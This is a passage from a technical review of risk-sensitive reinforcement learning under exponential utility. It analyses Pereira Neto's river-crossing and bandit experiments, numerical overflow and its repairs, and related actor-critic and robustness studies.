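A risk-neutral agent does best with five safe steps, but four or six are worse by only about half a step. The best plan changes quickly with λ. Among these nine plans, it has seven safe steps at λ = −0.1, four at 0.1, three at 0.2, two from 0.3 to 0.5 and one from 0.6 upwards. At λ = −0.2 and below, every plan that involves swimming has an infinite certainty-equivalent cost, so only the bridge remains. Over most of the range from −1.5 to 1.5, the best plan is therefore either the bridge or a single safe step, and the intermediate plans are best only in a narrow interval around zero.

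These switching points would move if the dissertation's experiments used discounting, but Pereira Neto reports neither the discount factor nor the exploration rate. The effect could be large. With γ = 0.9, the discounted cost is 9.42 for the 27 steps over the bridge and 9.28 for a successful 25-step crossing, a difference of 0.14 instead of 2. Borges, Delgado and Freire had earlier varied both the discount factor and the risk parameter in this domain in *Analysis of the Risk Sensitive Value Iteration Algorithm*, using the piecewise-linear rule of Mihatsch and Neuneier.

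### What the agents learned

Pereira Neto trained the river agents for 300 episodes per run. The policies learned with tabular EEU agreed with value iteration at most values of λ, but not close to zero. At λ = −0.2, different runs ended with four, five, six, seven and eight safe steps. According to the table, an agent trained at this setting could fall on 2 per cent of its attempts or on 29 per cent, depending only on the run.

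An average over runs would hide differences between the learned policies. A run with four safe steps and a run with eight average six, though neither learned a policy with six safe steps. The distributions that Pereira Neto plots beside the averages are therefore more informative than the averages.

The deep Q-network had a harder task because its input was a 100 × 100 pixel grey-scale image of the grid instead of its position, and it had to learn which features mattered. It had two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in images, followed by a layer of 216 units and one output for each of the four actions. With EEU, its results resembled those of the table at most settings, but they varied more between runs at some values of λ. At λ = 0.8, for example, the table always led to one safe step, while the network's policies differed from run to run.

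The scatter at λ = 0.8 differs from the scatter near zero. In the undiscounted calculation, one safe step has a certainty-equivalent cost of 13.8 and two have a cost of 14.5. The gap is small, but the tabular agents learned the lower-cost option every time with the same number of episodes. The additional variation must therefore come from the network or its training. The experiment cannot separate the possible causes, which include the image input, the replay memory, the target network and the optimiser.

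ETD worked over a narrower range of λ than EEU. Tabular Q-learning with ETD had numerical problems when λ was below −0.7 or above 1.2, although value iteration gave the same policies with ETD as with EEU throughout. When λ was near zero, the policies learned with ETD varied in much the same way as those learned with EEU. The deep Q-network also had numerical problems with ETD, but at fewer settings.

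Pereira Neto takes the network's better results as a sign that transformed temporal-difference errors suit neural-network training. A more specific possible explanation, which he did not test, is that his optimiser, Adam, limits the size of each step. Adam divides each adjustment by the recent size of the gradients, so the immediate change in each weight is at most a few times its normal size. A table with ETD applies an update of −2,000 in full. If this difference explains the network's advantage, capping the table's updates should help in a similar way.

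SITD learned proper policies for λ below −0.7, where ETD with a table failed. For λ above 1.2, it found no proper policy with a table and found one in some runs with the network. This is probably due in part to the soft indicator's weak response to outcomes that are worse than expected. At λ = 1.5, an outcome that is 1 worse than expected lowers an SITD estimate by 0.036 and an EEU estimate by 0.054. If the estimates start at 0 and every step has a reward of −1, almost all early outcomes are worse than expected, and the estimates have to fall before the agent can tell good routes from poor ones. For some λ, the SITD policies from value iteration also differed from those of EEU and ETD, as expected from SITD's different fixed point.

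### Why the policies scatter near zero

Pereira Neto concludes that λ is hard to calibrate near zero but does not explain why. One plausible explanation, inferred here from the update rules, is that the effect of λ becomes smaller than the noise that a fixed learning rate leaves in the estimates.

The bandit gives the clearest numbers. The risky arm's reward has a variance of 0.5. If a risk-neutral agent tracks it with a fixed learning rate α, the variance of the estimate settles at

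α/(2 − α) × 0.5

For α = 0.1, the variance of the estimate is 0.026, a standard deviation of 0.16. The exact risk adjustment to the arm's value at λ = −0.1 is only 0.025. The values learned by an agent at λ = −0.1 and another at λ = 0.1 should differ by 0.05, but with this much noise in each estimate, about 41 per cent of such pairs would have the two values in the wrong order. At λ = −5 the adjustment is 0.725, which noise with a standard deviation of 0.16 would rarely obscure.

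Shen and colleagues' algorithm shrinks the learning rate to 1/N at the N-th visit to a state-action pair. Even with this rate, a nearly neutral agent would have to pull the arm 800 times before the noise was as small as the adjustment of 0.025, but a bandit run has only 150 episodes.

The same comparison is possible in the river. A risk-neutral agent that has taken five safe steps and entered the water can expect to need 14.2 more steps if its next move succeeds, and 17.4 if the current pushes it south. With α = 0.1, this difference leaves noise of about 0.31 steps in its estimate, even if all its other estimates are exact. Taking four safe steps instead of five makes the route only about 0.5 steps longer on average, and taking six makes it about 0.6 steps longer. Since the estimates for later cells are also noisy, different runs could easily settle on different numbers of safe steps.

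This account fits λ = ±0.1 better than λ = −0.2, the setting in the dissertation's example. Without discounting, the bridge is the best plan at −0.2, with a certainty-equivalent cost of 27. Trying to swim just once, and taking the bridge after a fall, has a certainty-equivalent cost of at least 31. Noise of a few tenths of a step could not hide that difference.

A second mechanism could be at work there. An agent that enters the river high up rarely reaches the cells just above the waterfall, where it would learn how bad a fall is. Until it does, it will choose more like a risk-neutral agent, whose values for the plans with four to eight safe steps differ by at most 3.4 steps. This would also fit the general tendency of small samples to make EEU agents look too risk-neutral. However, if the dissertation's experiments used discounting, the margin at −0.2 may be much smaller, and noise alone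 might explain the result.

*Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how abruptly the margin between two actions can change when the risk parameter λ is near zero. A safe action gives no reward and leaves the agent where it is. A risky action gives a reward of 1 but has a 1 per cent chance of trapping the agent in a state with a reward of −10 per step forever. With γ = 0.9, a risk-neutral agent values the safe action at 0.826 and the risky one at 0.917. At λ = −0.11, the safe action's value is 0 and the risky one's is −47.59. For a risk-neutral learner with α = 0.1, the noise in the risky action's estimate would have a standard deviation of about 2.1, more than twenty times the margin. The slightly risk-averse learner has a margin of almost 48, but it must encounter the trap before it can benefit from that margin.

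If the noise explanation is right, a shrinking learning rate should reduce the scatter near zero. *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* reports the closest available experiment, which tests the two algorithms of Thoppe and colleagues. The first is the same as EEU for negative λ, except that it stores exp(λQ) instead of Q. The second keeps separate tables for the averaged exponentials and the values. Both algorithms use learning rates that shrink as the number of updates n grows. The first algorithm's rate is (n + 1)^−0.51, which is about 0.009 after 10,000 updates.

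The task is a 4 × 12 grid with a cliff along the bottom edge. The reward is −1 for each step and −30 for a fall. The agent slips 2 per cent of the time in the row next to the cliff, 80 per cent of the time in the middle row and never in the top row. The shortest route runs beside the cliff, where a slip can cause a fall. Each method trained for 500 episodes with 10 random seeds and γ = 0.9. The two settings of λ are about −0.0001 and −11 in this report's sign convention.

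Ordinary Q-learning preferred the short route along the cliff, and the EEU-like algorithm behaved similarly at λ = −0.0001. At λ = −11, both risk-sensitive algorithms chose routes further from the cliff, and the EEU-like one varied less between seeds. The result independently confirms that a large change in λ can change behaviour as expected under an EEU-type update. It doesn't settle the cause of the scatter, because the experiment included no fixed learning rate for comparison and tested no values of λ between almost risk-neutral and extremely risk-averse. A direct test would repeat the river crossing at λ between −0.3 and 0.3 with both fixed and shrinking learning rates.

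### How much the comparisons establish

EEU tracked the exact solution more reliably than ETD did. This is the strongest finding because it appeared in both tasks and the algebra of the updates predicts it. The values of λ at which the methods failed are much less likely to apply in other settings, because they depend on a reward of −1 per step, a learning rate of 0.1 and a limit of 300 episodes. An agent that learned slowly and had not reached the goal within that limit might have reached it later.

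The number of runs also limits what the river results can show. Pereira Neto reports 15 runs per setting when describing the experiments but 25 when presenting the EEU results for the table. If all 15 runs end with the same policy, the true share that would end differently could still be as high as 18 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. With 25 runs, the limit is 11 per cent. He reports no significance tests, so small differences between neighbouring values of λ, or between the table and the network, may be due to chance.

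Both tasks are small, and all the deep-learning results come from one network architecture on one grid. Small experiments are common in the field; *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* describes existing model-free methods for the criterion as limited to simple tasks and tabular settings. The count of safe steps is also a coarse measure, because two policies with the same count can behave differently once the agent is in the water.

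A policy that differs from the one found by value iteration is also not necessarily more dangerous. At λ = 0.8 the exact solution is to take one safe step and then swim. An agent that does this falls on nine attempts out of ten and needs 57 steps on average, but its policy is optimal under the criterion because a crossing without a fall takes only 11 steps. One is the smallest possible number of safe steps, so every network run that reached a different proper policy at this setting was more cautious than the exact solution. An agent that took five safe steps, for example, would fall on 16 per cent of attempts and reach the goal in 22 steps on average.

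The same kind of deviation can harm a risk-averse user. At λ = −0.2, the agents with four safe steps have a 29 per cent chance of falling on each attempt. An agent that falls in Pereira Neto's river loses some time and tries again, but Freire and Delgado's waterfall is a dead end, so 29 per cent of the agents would never reach the goal there.

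## Experiments: learning rate, reward size and numerical failure

Some runs in the river task ended without a usable policy. To find out why, Pereira Neto repeated the experiment at several learning rates α, with 15 runs of 300 episodes at each setting, and sorted the runs by how they ended. He then raised the penalty per step from 1 to 100 and tested two fixes for numerical errors.

These errors come from the limits of computer arithmetic. The standard double-precision format can store exp(x) only for x between about −745 and 710. Above that range exp(x) overflows, and below it exp(x) underflows to zero.

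### Four labels for a run

A run counts as a "proper policy" if its policy after 300 episodes brings the agent to the goal, and as an "overflow error" if the program overflows while computing a utility. The label for the remaining runs depends on the share of updates that underflowed in the last episode. If the share is below 20 per cent, the run is "not proper policy", and Pereira Neto expects more episodes would probably fix it. If it is 20 per cent or more, the run is an "underflow error", and he expects the agent would probably never reach the goal.

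The 20 per cent limit is a judgement, and a run above it may still recover. Suppose an ETD agent with λ = 1.5 and α = 0.1 has an estimate that is 1,000 too high. The exponential of −1,500 underflows to zero, so the update lowers the estimate by 0.1, as it would in exact arithmetic. After about 10,000 updates the estimate would be right again. Underflow here is a sign that the estimate is far from its target. Few experiments can visit one table entry 10,000 times, so the label is still useful as a warning.

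The "proper policy" label is lenient in another way. At λ = −0.2, for example, agents learned different policies that all count as proper, although value iteration gives only one policy. A chart of proper policies therefore shows that the agents learned workable policies, but not whether a stable policy has the wrong attitude to risk.

### The learning rate

Pereira Neto first tested α values of 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 in the bandit, with λ fixed at 5. EEU changed least, while ETD improved as α fell and SITD improved as α rose. The river task showed the same pattern, but EEU also failed to reach the goal in some runs at low α, most noticeably in the network at α = 0.01.

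The update formulas account for much of this. The following table shows how far one ordinary step lowers an estimate of 0 when α = 0.01, the reward is −1 and the next state's value is 0. The values are calculated from the formulas, not measured.

| λ | EEU | ETD | SITD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1.5 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 0.016 |
| −0.1 | 0.011 | 0.0011 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.0095 | 0.00095 | 0.0095 |
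| 1.5 | 0.0052 | 0.0078 | 0.0036 |

Lowering α shrinks EEU's updates much more for small errors than for large negative ones. At λ = −1, cutting α from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the steps from small errors about ten times smaller, but an error of −10 still lowers the estimate by 5.4, compared with 7.7 before. Since small errors make up most of the learning, a low α makes EEU slow without protecting it much from a single bad sample.

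In the network, α only affects the training target. At α = 0.01, a typical early error puts that target about 0.01 from the current prediction, and training on other states can easily shift the prediction by more than that. This may be why the network had more trouble than the table, though Pereira Neto did not test this explanation.

ETD overflowed less often at lower learning rates, in both the table and the network, but it more often failed to reach the goal when λ was near zero. It failed more often because its effective learning rate is α|λ|, which is only 0.001 at α = 0.01 and λ = ±0.1. Pereira Neto notes that more episodes would help in this case.

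The overflow usually takes two updates. At λ = 1.5 and α = 0.1, an outcome 5.6 better than expected raises an estimate by about 470. If that is now the highest estimate in its state, the target of the preceding state includes it, and the next exponent is around 710, which is large enough to overflow. With α = 0.01, the outcome has to be 7.2 better than expected for the same effect. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth therefore raises the threshold only slightly, which fits the finding that overflow became rarer but did not stop.

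SITD has no such jumps, so it gains little from a low learning rate. At λ = 1.5 and α = 0.01, a single disappointing outcome can lower an estimate by at most 0.0037, so falling from 0 to −10 takes at least 2,700 updates. Pereira Neto's learning curves for the tabular case at λ = 1.5 are consistent with this, since SITD needed far more episodes to converge than EEU or ETD.

These results also qualify the comparisons at a fixed α of 0.1, which is rather high for ETD when |λ| is large and rather low for SITD when λ is positive. EEU still works at more rates, which saves tuning, but a fair comparison of the best policy each update can learn would require tuning α separately for each update and each λ.

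### Counting sweeps

Value iteration has no sampling noise, so it isolates the effect of update speed. Pereira Neto also used a learning rate here, so each sweep through the states moved the values only part of the way to their targets. On the 10 × 10 grid, the number of sweeps EEU needed varied little with λ, while the number for ETD and SITD peaked near λ = 0. ETD peaks there because its step scales with α|λ|, which shrinks as λ approaches zero. SITD's peak is harder to explain because its step is about the same as EEU's when errors are small.

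He then ran five grids from 6 × 6 to 14 × 14, with α = 0.1 and λ at ±0.5 and ±1.5.

| Update | Fewest sweeps | Most sweeps | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EEU | 209 | 766 | 3.7 |
| SITD | 212 | 1,281 | 6.0 |
| ETD | 148 | 1,471 | 9.9 |

ETD has both the lowest and the highest count, so it is unpredictable rather than consistently slow. The four values of λ exclude the region near zero where ETD and SITD are slowest, so the table probably understates their disadvantage.

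The parameter values that make the calculation slow depend on the rule. In 2018, Borges and colleagues studied value iteration with the piecewise-linear rule, whose parameter κ runs from −1 (risk-seeking) to 1 (risk-averse), and found the reverse of the ETD pattern. On a river grid of 10 × 7 cells, the calculation was fast for κ between −0.5 and 0.5, whatever the discount factor, and slowest at ±0.99. This is consistent with the error bound for the rule. With γ = 0.99 and the step sizes they used, halving the error can take about 210 sweeps at κ = 0.5 and 13,900 at κ = 0.99.

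They also compared a fixed step size of 0.5 with one that depends on the risk parameter, α = 1/(1 + |κ|). Both gave the same policies, but the second learned faster, especially at κ = 0. With α = 1, small problems converged very quickly, but on large grids with positive rewards and γ near 1 the values grew to infinity. At κ = −0.99, for example, a step size of 1 multiplies a favourable error by 1.99 and an unfavourable one by 0.01. An estimate then overshoots its target and barely comes back down, much as ETD does at positive λ. So a rule with no exponential can also diverge if its step size is too large for its risk parameter.

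### A penalty of 100 per step

With a reward of −1 per step, EEU and SITD never overflowed in the river task. With a reward of −100 and α = 0.1, EEU overflowed for λ below −0.2 with tabular learning and below −0.1 with the deep Q-network. ETD overflowed in most settings with tabular learning and in all of them with the deep Q-network, and SITD overflowed at negative λ.

The limit for tabular Q-learning agrees well with a simple calculation. An exponential becomes too large to store when its exponent exceeds about 710. At λ = −0.2, each undiscounted step adds 20 to the exponent, so 35 steps stay below 710. The safe route over the bridge takes 27 steps, which brings the exponent to 540. At λ = −0.3, the same route brings it to 810, which causes an overflow.

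The overflow at λ = −0.3 also puts a lower bound on the discount factor γ, which the dissertation does not report. An EEU estimate that starts at 0 can never fall below −100/(1 − γ) in this task, so it can overflow in double precision at this λ only if γ is above about 0.957. If the other river experiments used the same γ, they discounted future rewards only lightly.

The network overflows at milder settings than the table, perhaps because its estimates, unlike the table's, can fall outside the range between the old value and the target. At λ = −0.2, a prediction below about −3,550 causes overflow. The threshold also depends on the number format. Neural-network software often uses single precision, which overflows when the exponent exceeds about 89. At λ = −0.2 and 100 per step, that limit would correspond to fewer than five steps.

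SITD's overflow is easier to fix, because its weight, 2/(1 + exp(−λδ)), is close to zero whenever the exponential is huge. Computing the weight as 2 exp(λδ)/(1 + exp(λδ)) in those cases gives the same value without overflow. A lack of overflow at positive λ doesn't show that an agent is learning well, because it can avoid overflow by learning almost nothing. At λ = 0.1 and α = 0.1, for example, a first reward of −100 lowers an estimate of 0 by only 0.0009.

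The larger penalty changed the decision problem as well as the arithmetic. Because λ is measured per unit of reward, λ = −0.2 with −100 per step produces the same preferences as λ = −20 with −1 per step. Even the mildest settings in this test, ±0.1, correspond to ±10 on the old scale, far outside the original range of −1.5 to 1.5. Without discounting, the exact solution at these settings is the bridge for every negative λ and a single safe step for every positive one.

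Dividing λ by 100 would restore the original problem. For EEU and SITD, it would also restore the original learning process, with every step 100 times larger. ETD's step, however, depends only on λδ, which would stay the same, so its estimates would move by the same small amounts as before but would need to move 100 times as far. An ETD user who rescales the rewards therefore has to adjust both λ and α.

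Borges and colleagues compared two reward schemes, −1 per step and a single reward of 1 at the goal, and found that reward design can change the policy without any numerical error. The two schemes gave the same policies for κ between −0.8 and 0.8, but different ones at ±0.99. At κ = −0.99 with −1 per step and γ of at least 0.7, the agent walked onto the bridge and then jumped into the river to reach the goal sooner.

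### What truncation repaired

Pereira Neto recorded the largest utility in each episode and found spikes in the ETD curves that came close to the largest number the computer can store. He concluded that even larger spikes probably caused the overflow errors. EEU has the same fixed point, so the errors came from ETD's intermediate calculations.

The obvious fix is to truncate the exponential, as Shen and colleagues do, when the TD error falls outside an interval set by γ and the largest reward. In the table, with a reward of −1 per step, this removed the overflow errors. Agents with negative λ then learned proper policies, but most with positive λ did not, and their runs had more underflow errors as λ or α increased. At λ = 1.0, the truncated version failed even though plain ETD had succeeded.

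The difference between the signs makes sense, because at positive λ a spike raises the estimate and the error spreads to the preceding states. Truncation still allows very large spikes. For γ = 0.96 and λ = 1.5, the interval extends to 50, and an error of 50 raises an ETD estimate by about 4 × 10^31 at α = 0.1.

Once the estimate is this large, it cannot in practice come back down. Later updates lower it by around 0.1, and subtracting 0.1 from a double-precision number above about 10^15 leaves the number unchanged. The pessimistic reading of the underflow label is justified in this case, because a run that would have stopped with an overflow error instead continues with a value that later updates cannot correct.

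But this can't explain the result at λ = 1.0. The plain and truncated updates are identical unless an error falls outside the interval, in which case the plain update is larger. The dissertation doesn't explain the result, which could be due to an implementation detail or chance in a small number of runs.

In the network, truncated ETD found fewer proper policies than plain ETD and still overflowed. This may be partly because the network trains on squared errors, and the square of a target of 10^31 is too large for single precision. With a reward of −100 per step, truncation was unlikely to help much even in the table, because at γ = 0.96 the interval extends to 5,000 and the exponential can overflow inside it whenever |λ| is above 0.14.

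### What log-sum-exp repaired

EEU with log-sum-exp found a proper policy at every λ in the table, even with a reward of −100 per step, and it outperformed all the other methods in the network. It is the clearest success among the repairs and requires rewriting one line of the algorithm.

*Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the EEU update in logarithmic form and credits it to Borkar, but a program that evaluates the formula as written still has to compute exp(λQ), which can overflow. Subtracting the larger exponent first prevents this. It also prevents underflow at positive λ, where both terms can become zero and the program would have to take the logarithm of zero.

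The smaller term may still underflow. According to *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (2019), a numerical analysis of the technique, underflow is harmful only when the lost terms add up to a significant share of the sum. This cannot happen with EEU's two terms.

The rewritten update is mathematically the same, so it is just as slow in the direction where EEU is slow. At λ = 1.5 and α = 0.1, an estimate can fall by at most 0.07 per update, while each step in this test has a reward of −100. Even the shortest crossing has a total reward of −1,100, and an estimate that starts at 0 needs about 15,700 updates to fall that far. An agent may find its way to the goal long before then, and the run counts as proper although its values are still badly wrong. The label also doesn't distinguish between agents that learned the bridge route and agents that learned the single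 safe step in the exact solution.

Other deep-learning methods use the same rearrangement. *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-Learning* (2025) applies it to an average over sampled next states. Its error analysis separates numerical error from errors due to sampling, function approximation and incomplete training. A safer formula can reduce only the numerical error.

The sign of λ determines which value to subtract. *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts* (2024) rewrites the training target of a related algorithm by subtracting the next state's highest Q-value within the exponents, which keeps them at or below zero when λ is positive. When λ is negative, the lowest Q-value must be subtracted instead, because multiplying by λ reverses the order. Pereira Neto's version avoids the issue by comparing the exponents after the multiplication.

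*Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* changes the gradient instead of the target. When its network learned exp(Q) directly, the algorithm found the optimal policy at only one of the tested settings of the risk parameter. In the modified version, the network outputs Q, but the training loss still compares exponentials. The gradient of that loss is a factor between −1 and 1 multiplied by an exponential that can be enormous. The algorithm scales the exponential down by subtracting a constant from the exponent, and it also clips the gradient. With these changes, it learned optimal policies at all the tested settings.

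That approach has an advantage over a network trained on EEU targets. Its loss averages the exponentials before any logarithm is taken, so without clipping its fixed point is the correct certainty equivalent and rare losses keep their full weight. Clipping can reduce that weight, because the rarest and worst outcomes have the largest exponentials.

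## Experiments on larger and applied tasks

Value iteration can check every policy on a 10 × 10 grid, but not in tasks where positions and speeds vary continuously, so researchers judge agents in those tasks by the returns they earn and the risks they avoid. Two studies, both run entirely in simulation, show how the exponential criterion behaves in such tasks. In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco built a more numerically stable algorithm and tested it on simulated robots. Noorani and colleagues trained agents in one environment and tested them in altered versions of it. Both studies call the risk parameter β and use the same sign convention as for λ.

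### Why a network struggles with exponentiated returns

In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a hinged pole upright and earns 1 for every step the pole stays up. When Granados and Pacheco's network learned exponentials directly, it found an optimal policy for this task at only one setting. They trained it for 200,000 steps at λ values of −1, −0.1, 0.1 and 1. The estimates and gradients were almost zero for negative λ, and orders of magnitude larger than those of an ordinary deep Q-network for positive λ.

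The size of the returns explains both failures. The experiment used a discount factor of 0.99, which keeps the return below 100. At λ = 1, the network may therefore have to output numbers up to e^100, or about 3 × 10^43, which single precision cannot store. At λ = −1, the exponential of the same return is about 4 × 10^−44, which is nearly indistinguishable from zero.

Even at λ = −0.1, returns of 50 and 100 have exponentials of 0.0067 and 0.00005. A network that outputs zero for both therefore has a squared error below 0.00005, which leaves it almost no error to learn from.

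In the version that learns logarithms, which succeeded at all four settings, the output divided by λ was close to the values of the ordinary deep Q-network. Granados and Pacheco note that this is unsurprising because CartPole is deterministic, and when an action always has the same result, the certainty equivalent equals the return for any λ. The experiment is therefore a good test of the arithmetic but not of attitudes to risk, since the task involves hardly any risk.

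The printed formulas take the maximum of the exponentiated values over the next actions for both signs of λ. For negative λ, a larger exponential means a lower return, so the maximum would select the worst action and the minimum is needed. The agents learned well at negative λ, which suggests that the published code handles this correctly, but anyone who reimplements the method should check this step.

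### What clipping does to rare losses

The stable version subtracts a constant from the exponents in its gradient and then clips them. The constant is the smallest exponent in the training batch if λ is negative, or the largest if λ is positive. In the robot experiments, Granados and Pacheco set the clipping limits at −5 and 5, so no transition can have more than about 148 (e^5) times the weight of another in the same batch.

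This limit matters because the risk sensitivity comes entirely from the weights. The rest of the gradient responds equally to outcomes better and worse than expected. If every transition in a batch has the same weight, the update pulls the estimate towards a value between the mean and the median of the targets, and λ has no effect on the agent's attitude to risk.

The gamble with a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 10 has a certainty equivalent of −3.14 at λ = −1. For the estimate to settle at this value, the loss must have about 950 times the weight of an ordinary outcome. With the limit at 148, the estimate settles at about −0.16 if the batch contains only this gamble. In a mixed batch, both exponents may exceed the limit. The two outcomes then have equal weight, and the estimate moves to about −0.001, which is closer to zero than the average reward of −0.01.

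The robot experiments used much smaller values of λ, but the same arithmetic applies to larger losses. At λ = −0.05, an agent would undervalue a one-in-a-thousand loss of 200 in the same proportion.

A second approximation affects how the agent chooses its actions. The algorithm is an actor-critic method, in which one network, the actor, selects actions and another, the critic, estimates their value. Earlier methods for this criterion multiplied the actor's gradient by the exponential of the whole episode's return, which made the gradient extremely noisy. Granados and Pacheco derive a gradient without this factor for deterministic policies.

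Their exact gradient weights each state by how often it would occur if an adversary altered the probabilities, so a risk-averse actor trains more on dangerous states. The practical version uses states from the replay memory at their ordinary frequency. Granados and Pacheco prove that a small enough step with this approximation never makes a tabular policy worse, but the proof does not cover neural networks.

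### The grid agent that never arrived

Granados and Pacheco first tested the exponential updates with values stored in a table, on a 10 × 10 grid with a cliff, before turning to robots. Each move carries a penalty of 1, a fall carries a penalty of 10 and ends the episode, and with probability 0.2 the agent moves to a random neighbouring cell. They trained for 50,000 episodes with a discount factor of 0.85. Agents with negative λ took longer routes away from the cliff, agents with positive λ walked along its edge, and agents with λ close to zero behaved as if risk-neutral. At λ = −10 the values exploded and the learned policy could not reach the destination.

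They attribute this failure to numerical instability, but the criterion itself may be partly responsible. If all four neighbouring cells are equally likely after a slip, each has a probability of 0.05. From almost any cell, at least one of these slips takes the agent neither to the goal nor over the cliff. Without discounting, every policy would then have an infinite certainty-equivalent cost once |λ| reaches log 20, or about 3, so at λ = −10 only the discount factor keeps the values finite.

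Even with discounting, the problem is not easy to solve. At λ = −10, the imaginary adversary incurs a penalty of only about 0.3 for forcing a particular slip, while the agent incurs a penalty of 1 for each extra step. The agent therefore values its position as if nearly every move will go wrong, and its choice of action makes little difference to the result. Value iteration at λ = −10 would have shown whether the exact policy reaches the goal. Without it, we can't tell whether the agent failed to learn or found a fairly accurate solution to the wrong objective.

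### Noisy regions for simulated robots

The larger experiments use MuJoCo, a physics simulator commonly used to test robot control. An earlier version of the paper includes a test on an inverted pendulum, a continuous task similar to CartPole. Granados and Pacheco added noise with mean 0 and variance 1 to the reward whenever the cart was to the right of a certain point. Their agent sought out the noisy region at λ = 1 and avoided it at λ = −1, and it earned high average returns in both cases. The comparison algorithm, the risk-sensitive actor-critic (R-AC) of Noorani and colleagues, earned low returns and was neither consistently risk-seeking nor consistently risk-averse. Each result is based on five runs.

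The main tests use three simulated bodies called Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant. The agent earns reward for speed in either direction, but on one side of the starting area the reward also contains zero-mean noise, with a standard deviation of 10 for Swimmer and HalfCheetah and 7 for Ant. A risk-averse agent should therefore move toward the other side.

For normally distributed noise, the certainty equivalent falls by |λ|/2 times the variance at each step, so the strength of the incentive is easy to calculate. The table covers every λ value that Granados and Pacheco tried for the two exponential algorithms.

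| λ | Penalty per noisy step, Swimmer and HalfCheetah | Penalty per noisy step, Ant | Tried for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.0025 | 0.125 | 0.06 | new algorithm |
| −0.01 | 0.5 | 0.25 | both |
| −0.05 | 2.5 | 1.2 | both |
| −0.1 | 5 | 2.5 | R-AC |
| −1 | 50 | 24.5 | R-AC |

The last row is impossible to learn accurately in practice. With a standard deviation of 10, the expected exponential at λ = −1 depends mostly on rewards around −100, ten standard deviations below the mean. A training run of a million steps will practically never contain such a reward. At λ = −0.05, the most important rewards are around −5, half a standard deviation below the mean, which the agent sees often.

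Granados and Pacheco trained each algorithm ten times for a million steps. Their own agent spent little time in the noisy regions and had average returns comparable to the other methods. It outperformed R-AC on all three bodies. Overall, it did about as well as mean-variance policy iteration, which penalises the variability of rewards without any exponential, and it did better on Ant, the body with the most dimensions. The exponential criterion can therefore compete with simpler risk measures on these tasks, but the results are only a limited reason to prefer it.

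The tasks are also easier than they look. The noise has mean zero and speed counts in both directions, so an agent that can move equally well both ways gives up little or no expected reward by avoiding the noisy side. Any negative λ from −0.0025 to −1 then favours the same policy. The tests can detect whether an agent has the right sign of risk sensitivity, but an agent that behaved as though λ were ten times too large or too small could score just as well.

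Another weakness of the comparison with R-AC is that the smallest |λ| Granados and Pacheco tried for it was 0.01, four times the smallest for their own algorithm. R-AC's critic predicts exponentials directly, so it needs a small |λ| more than the other methods do. If an agent earned 5 per step, its discounted return could reach 500, and at λ = −0.01 the critic would have to learn numbers as small as e^−5, or about 0.007. R-AC might have performed better at λ = −0.0025.

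Granados and Pacheco warn that the exponential may still make updates unstable in some cases and that λ must be tuned for each task. The robot curves show only the chosen setting for each algorithm, not how much worse the other candidates were. Someone applying the method to a new robot would have to repeat the search and would need a measure of success other than the certainty equivalent, because certainty equivalents at different λ are not comparable.

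### Training with one pole and testing with another

Noorani and colleagues make the strongest case that a moderate λ is useful in practice. They wanted policies that keep working when the environment changes, for example when a controller trained in a simulator operates a real machine. In their main experiment, they trained agents to balance a pole of length 0.5 in CartPole and tested them on poles with lengths between 0.2 and 0.8. They measured the average return and the conditional value-at-risk, which here is the average of the worst tenth of outcomes. Each result combines ten training runs with different random seeds.

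The experiments tested two algorithms. The simpler one is a version of REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that updates the policy at the end of each episode, making each action taken more or less likely depending on the return that followed. The ordinary version weights this change by the return R, and the risk-sensitive version by exp(λR)/λ. The second algorithm, R-AC, updates after every step and uses a critic.

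REINFORCE agents with λ = −0.1 and λ = 0.1 approached a near-optimal policy faster than risk-neutral agents did. At the original pole length, the three did not differ significantly in average return or in the average of the worst tenth. The risk-neutral agent did very well near the training length but deteriorated quickly at other lengths. Both risk-sensitive agents remained stable over a wider range of lengths, and the risk-averse agent was the most robust.

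R-AC produced a similar pattern at much smaller values of λ. With λ at −0.001 and 0.005, it performed as well after 2,000 training episodes as the risk-neutral actor-critic did after 5,000. Values of 0.005 and 0.01 made the policies slightly more robust to changes in pole length, while −0.001, −0.005 and −0.01 made them much more robust. When λ was varied from −0.01 to 0.01 with pole lengths of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, performance was more stable for negative values. Noorani and colleagues conclude that a user needs to choose the right sign and a value near zero, but not a precise value.

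### A preference or a better learning signal?

The robustness in CartPole may not come from the attitude to risk that λ is supposed to express. With a discount factor of 0.99, the widest possible gamble is an even chance of a return of 0 or 100, which averages 50. Its certainty equivalent is 48.7 at λ = −0.001, 38.0 at −0.01 and 6.9 at −0.1. An agent at λ = −0.001 is therefore almost risk-neutral even for this gamble, yet R-AC was already much more robust at that setting.

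The robustness guarantee based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence does not explain the result either. CartPole's transitions are deterministic, so changing the pole's length leads to states that had zero probability under the original transitions. This makes the divergence infinite, so the bound guarantees nothing.

One remaining explanation is that the agent's actions are random during training. This gives a risk-averse agent a reason to stay in positions where one bad action would not drop the pole, and these positions probably also leave more room for error when the pole is longer or shorter.

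Another explanation is that λ changes which experiences the agent learns from. The table below gives the weight REINFORCE applies to an action, depending on the return that followed it. A negative weight makes the action less likely.

| Return after the action | Ordinary weight | λ = −0.1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = −0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | −3.7 | 27 | −990 |
| 50 | 50 | −0.07 | 1,484 | −951 |
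| 90 | 90 | −0.001 | 81,031 | −914 |

At λ = −0.1 the agent learns almost only from failures, and its policy hardly changes once it balances the pole well. At λ = 0.1 it learns mainly from its best episodes. Either way of learning can be faster in a task with one clear goal, which would explain why both negative and positive values helped. Noorani and colleagues suggest that risk-seeking agents can find good policies faster because they emphasise high returns, provided exploration produces some.

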